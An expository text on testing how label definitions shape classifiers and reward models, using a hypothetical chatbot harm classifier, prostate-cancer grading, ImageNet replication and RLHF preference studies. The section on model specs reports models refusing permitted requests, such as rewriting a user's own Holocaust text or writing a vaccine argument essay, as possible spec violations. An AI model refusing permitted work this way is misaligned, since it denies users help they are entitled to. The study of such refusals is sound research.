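When somebody objects to a laboratory's definition, the laboratory can find out how much the objection matters. It can write down the definition the objector prefers, have raters relabel the same cases under it, train a second model on the new labels and compare the two models. Hekler and colleagues ran a two-definition version when they trained one network on biopsy results and another on dermatologists' opinions. The general procedure has five steps:

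1. Write two or more definitions that informed people would defend for the same product.
2. Draw one sample of cases and have raters label all of it under each definition. Each definition needs its own raters, because people who have just applied one rule may carry it over to the next.
3. Have a separate group label part of the sample again under one of the definitions. This shows how much the labels change when the definition doesn't.
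4. Train a model on each set of labels, using the same training cases and settings. Repeat the training a few times, since results vary by chance.
5. Score every model on the same held-out cases against every set of labels.

### A harm classifier under three definitions

Suppose a company wants a classifier that blocks harmful replies from its chatbot. Its staff disagree about what "harmful" means, so they write down three definitions:

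- Misuse: the reply gives practical help to someone who wants to hurt another person.
- Accident: a user who follows the reply could be seriously injured or fall ill.
- Policy: the reply contains something on the company's list of banned content.

Raters label 6,000 replies under each definition. The company trains three classifiers on 5,000 of them and tests all three on the other 1,000. The accuracies in the table are invented.

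| Training labels | Misuse labels | Accident labels | Policy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 91% | 78% | 83% |
| Accident | 79% | 88% | 76% |
| Policy | 85% | 76% | 93% |

The diagonal (91%, 88% and 93%) shows how well each classifier learned its own definition. A company that considered only one definition would see only one of these figures and would probably be satisfied with it. The diagonal doesn't show which definition is best. The Policy classifier may score highest only because a list of banned content is easy to apply. A rule that counted every reply containing the word "knife" as harmful would be even easier to apply, but it would be a poor definition of harm.

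The drops off the diagonal are easiest to interpret within a column, where the labels stay the same and only the training differs. Against Accident labels, the Accident classifier scores 88% and the Policy classifier 76%, so a company that wants to prevent accidents would lose 12 percentage points by training on Policy labels. Comparing figures along a row is less informative because some sets of labels are harder to predict than others.

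As with the skin cancer networks, a better classifier wouldn't close the gap, because the Misuse and Accident labels agree on only 79% of the test replies. The repeat labelling in step 3 shows how much of the other 21% is ordinary disagreement between raters. If two groups applying the Misuse definition agree on 93% of replies, most of the 21% comes from the definitions. If they agree on only 80%, the company has learned little about the definitions and should first make its instructions clearer.

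Tired raters may become more lenient under every definition, so relabelling under new written rules wouldn't reveal the change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference labels for changes in a rater's state during the work. Repeating questions later in a session could also help detect them.

Eighty replies are harmful under Misuse but not Accident, and 130 are harmful under Accident but not Misuse. Because the definitions conflict in both directions, moving the cut-off wouldn't turn the Misuse classifier into the Accident one.

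The averages don't show who would notice the difference. All three definitions give the same label to 700 of the test replies, and the company should read the 300 on which they disagree.

| Harmful under | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accident only | 90 | Tells a user with chest pain to rest until Monday |
| Misuse and Policy | 60 | Explains how to track a former partner's phone in secret |
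| Policy only | 50 | Gives a schoolbook history of nerve gas |
| Misuse and Accident | 40 | Explains how to wire a fence to the mains to shock trespassers |
| Accident and Policy | 40 | Describes how to make fireworks at home |
| Misuse only | 20 | Drafts messages meant to make a colleague doubt their own memory |

Of the 90 replies in the top row, the Accident classifier blocks 65, the Misuse classifier 14 and the Policy classifier 6. If most of these replies concern health, the choice of definition affects people who ask medical questions much more than it affects everyone else.

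A laboratory testing a reward model also needs to train a chatbot with each version and compare the chatbots' replies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two ways of training AI judges to supply rewards. The kind of judge that was more accurate on held-out labels produced the weaker model in seven of eight matched comparisons, although the study measured this with a learned reference model rather than human judgments.

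### Cheaper checks

With three raters per reply, the company's test needs 54,000 judgements, which cost $27,000 at 50 cents each. The company would have spent $9,000 of that anyway to label the replies under one definition. With doctors at $5 a judgement, the total would be $270,000. A company can save money by testing a single model against the different sets of labels, but this fills in only one row of the table.

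Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, planned a check of this kind before testing their software, which diagnoses and grades prostate cancer from biopsy images. Their slides come from laboratories in several countries, and most are labelled with local pathologists' grades. If the software agrees less with the Finnish grades than with the French ones, it may be less accurate on the Finnish slides, or Finnish pathologists may grade differently.

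To separate these explanations, the researchers plan to repeat their main analysis using one lead pathologist's grades as the standard. That pathologist regraded 543 slides, between 41 and 72 from each of nine collections. Because the researchers named this second standard in advance, they can't try several pathologists and report the one who agrees best with the software. The protocol also forbids changes to the software once validation begins.

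The check can show that differences between sites come from the local graders, but it can't show that the lead pathologist is right. The same pathologist also graded the largest collection used to develop the software, so good agreement with those grades would partly reflect testing the software against a grader it had learned from. Another planned analysis is more independent. It tests whether the software agrees with panels of 10 or 11 pathologists, on slides from Austria and Germany, as well as the panel members agree with one another. The subsets are also small. If two sets of grades matched on 80% of 66 slides, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way.

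Under the protocol, experts will regrade slides with serious errors, such as a slide that the software classified as benign and the original pathologist diagnosed as a clear cancer. The experts won't see either diagnosis. This should catch typing mistakes and mixed-up slides. But it can raise the software's score and hardly ever lower it, because nobody re-examines the slides on which the software and the original pathologist made the same mistake. Also regrading a random sample of the slides on which they agreed would remove this advantage.

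Researchers can also rebuild a test set from scratch to see whether scores depend on details that nobody regarded as choices. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) followed ImageNet's original procedure with new photographs from the same website. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs, though their ranking barely changed. The researchers then tried three rules for choosing photographs from one pool, based on how many crowd workers had agreed that each photograph showed the object named.

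| Rule for including a photograph | Average share of workers who agreed | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the agreement levels in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the most agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues had removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand, so the 14-point spread comes from their choice of correctly labelled ones. The spread is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of nearly all the neural networks they tested. A rebuilt test set can therefore show the effect of choosing different cases. It is a weak test of the property being labelled or the labelling instructions, because the researchers deliberately copy both.

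Rebuilding a dataset can also introduce errors, as *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so some confusing ones got high agreement by luck. The new pool probably contained more confusing photographs than ImageNet did, so matching the two on measured agreement let too many of them in. After Engstrom and colleagues collected judgements from 40 workers per photograph and corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

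The harm classifier's developers could make the same mistake if they relabelled only replies on which three raters had been unanimous. Three raters drawn from an evenly divided population will all agree a quarter of the time, so some replies that had seemed clear would look disputed the second time even if the definition hadn't changed. This is another reason to include the repeat labelling.

Later outcomes can reveal a mistake that every rater shares. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, for example, checked models trained on health spending against the chronic illnesses patients had in the following year. The chatbot company could look for injuries among users who got replies labelled harmless. This tests the match between label and construct more directly than any relabelling, but few users would report an injury, and some only months later. The company also couldn't learn whether a blocked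 reply would have hurt anyone.

### How wrong can the labels be?

When outcomes are unavailable, a company can calculate how wrong its labels would have to be before a conclusion fails. Suppose raters label 100 of 1,000 replies about medicines as harmful, and the classifier blocks 80 of those 100. The company has promised to block at least 70% of harmful replies, so it appears to beat its target by 10 percentage points.

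In the worst case, every wrong label belongs to a harmful reply that the raters called harmless and the classifier let through. If there are w of these, the true share blocked is

80/(100 + w)

The share of harmful replies that the classifier catches could fall below 70% if 15 labels are wrong, so a promise to catch at least 70% could fail with only 1.5% of the labels wrong. With 20 wrong labels, the share could be as low as 67%, or as high as 100% if the 20 replies that the classifier missed were really harmless. Harmful replies are rare, so a few errors among the many replies labelled harmless can change the result substantially.

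*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of calculation for measures of fairness between groups. The user states how the labels might be wrong, sets a limit on how many are wrong, and gets the range of results consistent with the data. One example uses the *Adult* census data and a classifier trained to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and the data left out up to 5% of the population, the gap in error rates could reach the measure's maximum.

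They also examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to study fairness. Demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, was the most robust measure, and measures that use the outcome labels were more fragile. Demographic parity is robust to wrong outcome labels because it ignores them, so it can't show whether the right people got the favourable decisions. Its robustness is therefore not a good reason to prefer it.

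The bounds are worst cases, and they don't show how many labels are wrong. The company could estimate that by regrading a few hundred replies. If 4% of the labels turned out to be wrong, mostly because raters had missed harmful replies, the 70% promise would be in doubt. Analysts can narrow the bounds by making assumptions, such as that everyone recorded as reoffending did reoffend. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security, and advise starting with as few as possible.

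### Looking for conflicts between written principles

A laboratory that trains a chatbot from written principles can search those principles for conflicts before an AI judge has to apply them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, began with a list of more than 3,000 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had AI models write requests that forced a choice between the two. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

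The researchers analysed more than 300,000 of these scenarios. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and Claude 4 Opus rated how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged widely in more than 70,000 scenarios.

Much of that may only reflect what different companies want. The more informative part of the study covers five OpenAI models, which share one published specification. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each model's answers complied with it. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where their answers disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five answers differ widely, at least one would normally be acceptable, so a failure by all five suggests that the principles may leave no way to comply. For instance, the model must assume good intentions under one principle and restrict dangerous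 information under another. If a request might come from either a researcher or a criminal, any response can breach one of them.

The figure of 9.7% depends on the judges, whose agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42). It would have been 49.4% if one judge's objection had been enough. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as useful evidence of unclear wording. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. One judge thought the refusal respected the user's real interests, while another thought it broke the specification, which lets users have their own text transformed. A laboratory that trained on such verdicts would get a different label depending on which judge it chose.

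Models may agree on a response that their specification doesn't support, so agreement doesn't prove that a principle is clear. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues think this conflicts with the specification's principle that no topic is off limits, though one could defend the refusal using its principles on factual accuracy. Searching for disagreement between models would miss this case. Where the search does find a problem, the researchers recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit rules for edge cases, but somebody still has to decide what those rules should be.

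### Recovering a definition from preference labels

Many laboratories train on preference labels that come without the raters' instructions, so they have no written definition to test. They can instead try to work out what the labels reward. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early method in which a language model summarises preference data as written principles.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead convert each reply in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. They train a small network to represent each difference using a few of 32 recurring features, and use a language model to put the features into words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred, after controlling for length. They applied this method to seven datasets, and the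 table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 data) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
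| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

LMArena's voters tended to reject refusals even when the other reply was unsafe, while Anthropic's raters preferred refusals over harmful help. Developers often mix such datasets, which gives a reward model two opposite definitions of a good reply to a dangerous request.

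The features account for only about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, and they are correlations. Community Alignment's raters tended to reject responses that raised sustainability, though three-quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues think the main reason was that the topic was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic, even when someone asks about greener heating.

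Researchers can ask people why they chose a reply. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) built a system that shows people, after each choice, what a model would infer about their preferences, and lets them correct it. In two experiments with about 450 participants each, these corrections helped the model predict other choices about moral dilemmas and films. Raters of chatbot replies could presumably make similar corrections, such as deleting the inference "dislikes sustainability" when they chose a reply because it was more relevant.

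Movva and colleagues also show that identical instructions can produce datasets that measure different things. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four replies with diverse values, and these differed more in content. Raters can't express a preference about something that never varies between the replies they see, so a laboratory should check how the replies vary before it pays for labels.

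The same paper contains something close to a cross-definition test. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on LMArena's votes, then retrained it after reversing up to 1,000 labels on pairs in which one reply refused and the other was unsafe. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), while accuracy on other skills stayed about the same. Ranking chatbots with these labels reversed moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points on LMArena's rating scale.

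The researchers changed the labels directly instead of giving raters new instructions, and they judged success by one outside benchmark with its own definition of safety. Few published experiments seem to change only the raters' instructions and then retrain a reward model, so it is hard to say how typical an effect of this size is.

### What to do when definitions diverge

The company with three harm classifiers could narrow its claims. It could say that the Misuse classifier blocks replies that help people hurt others, instead of calling it a harm classifier. It could also report accuracy separately for the 700 replies on which all three definitions agree, where the Misuse classifier scores 96%. Mulliqi and colleagues plan a similar analysis for two features of prostate cancer that pathologists sometimes call borderline. Their main analysis will count borderline slides as negative, and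 a second will leave them out. The company would have to report that the 96% figure excludes 30% of the sample, or readers would think that the classifier handles hard cases well.

Another option is to abstain when the definitions conflict. This works well for pathology software, which can leave a doubtful slide to a pathologist. A chatbot has to send a reply or withhold it, so abstaining requires a default, and the default amounts to another definition. If the company sends every contested reply, it blocks only the 14% of the sample that is harmful under all three definitions, compared with 44% if it withholds every contested reply.

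People could review the contested replies instead. If the chatbot sent a million replies a day and 2% were contested, reviewers spending two minutes on each would need about 670 hours a day, the work of more than 80 full-time staff. The reviewers would also need to know which definition to apply. Review helps most when the reviewers have information the classifier lacks, such as the user's earlier conversations.

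The remaining option is to choose a definition openly, which the company has to do for replies it must handle at once. It might use the Accident definition for health questions and the Misuse definition for everything else, and publish its reason and the cases that change. This combination is a fourth definition, so it needs its own row and column in the table. Blocking everything that is harmful under either Misuse or Accident would be simpler, but it would block 39% of the sample, compared with 26% under Misuse alone.

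### Who writes the list of alternatives?

A weakness of the test is that someone has to choose which definitions to compare. A company could compare three versions of its own policy, find that they give nearly the same results, and announce that its classifier is robust. Even an honest team may leave out a definition that people unlike them would find obvious.

The list matters even more if the company picks the classifier with the best average score. In the table of accuracies, the averages are 84.7% for Policy, 84.0% for Misuse and 81.0% for Accident. If someone adds a reworded Accident definition that produces the same labels, the averages become 82.5%, 82.5% and 82.75%, and the Accident classifier moves from last place to first even though no classifier has changed. Averaging counts each definition on the list equally, even a reworded duplicate, so the company shouldn't use it to choose.

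The choice of cases raises a similar difficulty. Fawkes and colleagues describe a firm that has discriminated for so long that women know not to apply. Its hiring may look fair among the people who do apply. Whether to judge the firm by its own applicants or by everyone who applies for similar jobs depends on the purpose of the test, and the researchers say there is no universal solution.

No list of definitions can be complete, but this weakens a claim that classifiers are robust to the choice of definition more than a finding that they depend on it. If two reasonable definitions produce classifiers that treat chest pain differently, adding other definitions to the list won't change that result. If three definitions agree, however, the finding covers only those three. The company can make the list harder to rig by fixing it before labelling starts, as Mulliqi and colleagues did with their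 second set of grades, and by asking likely objectors to write some of the definitions.

It can also let outsiders extend the list later. A patients' group with its own definition of harm could add a column to the table without training a classifier. Three raters would label the 1,000 test replies, for about $1,500 at 50 cents a judgement, and the group would score the existing classifiers against those labels. The company would have to share the replies and the classifiers' outputs, or let an independent auditor run the comparison.
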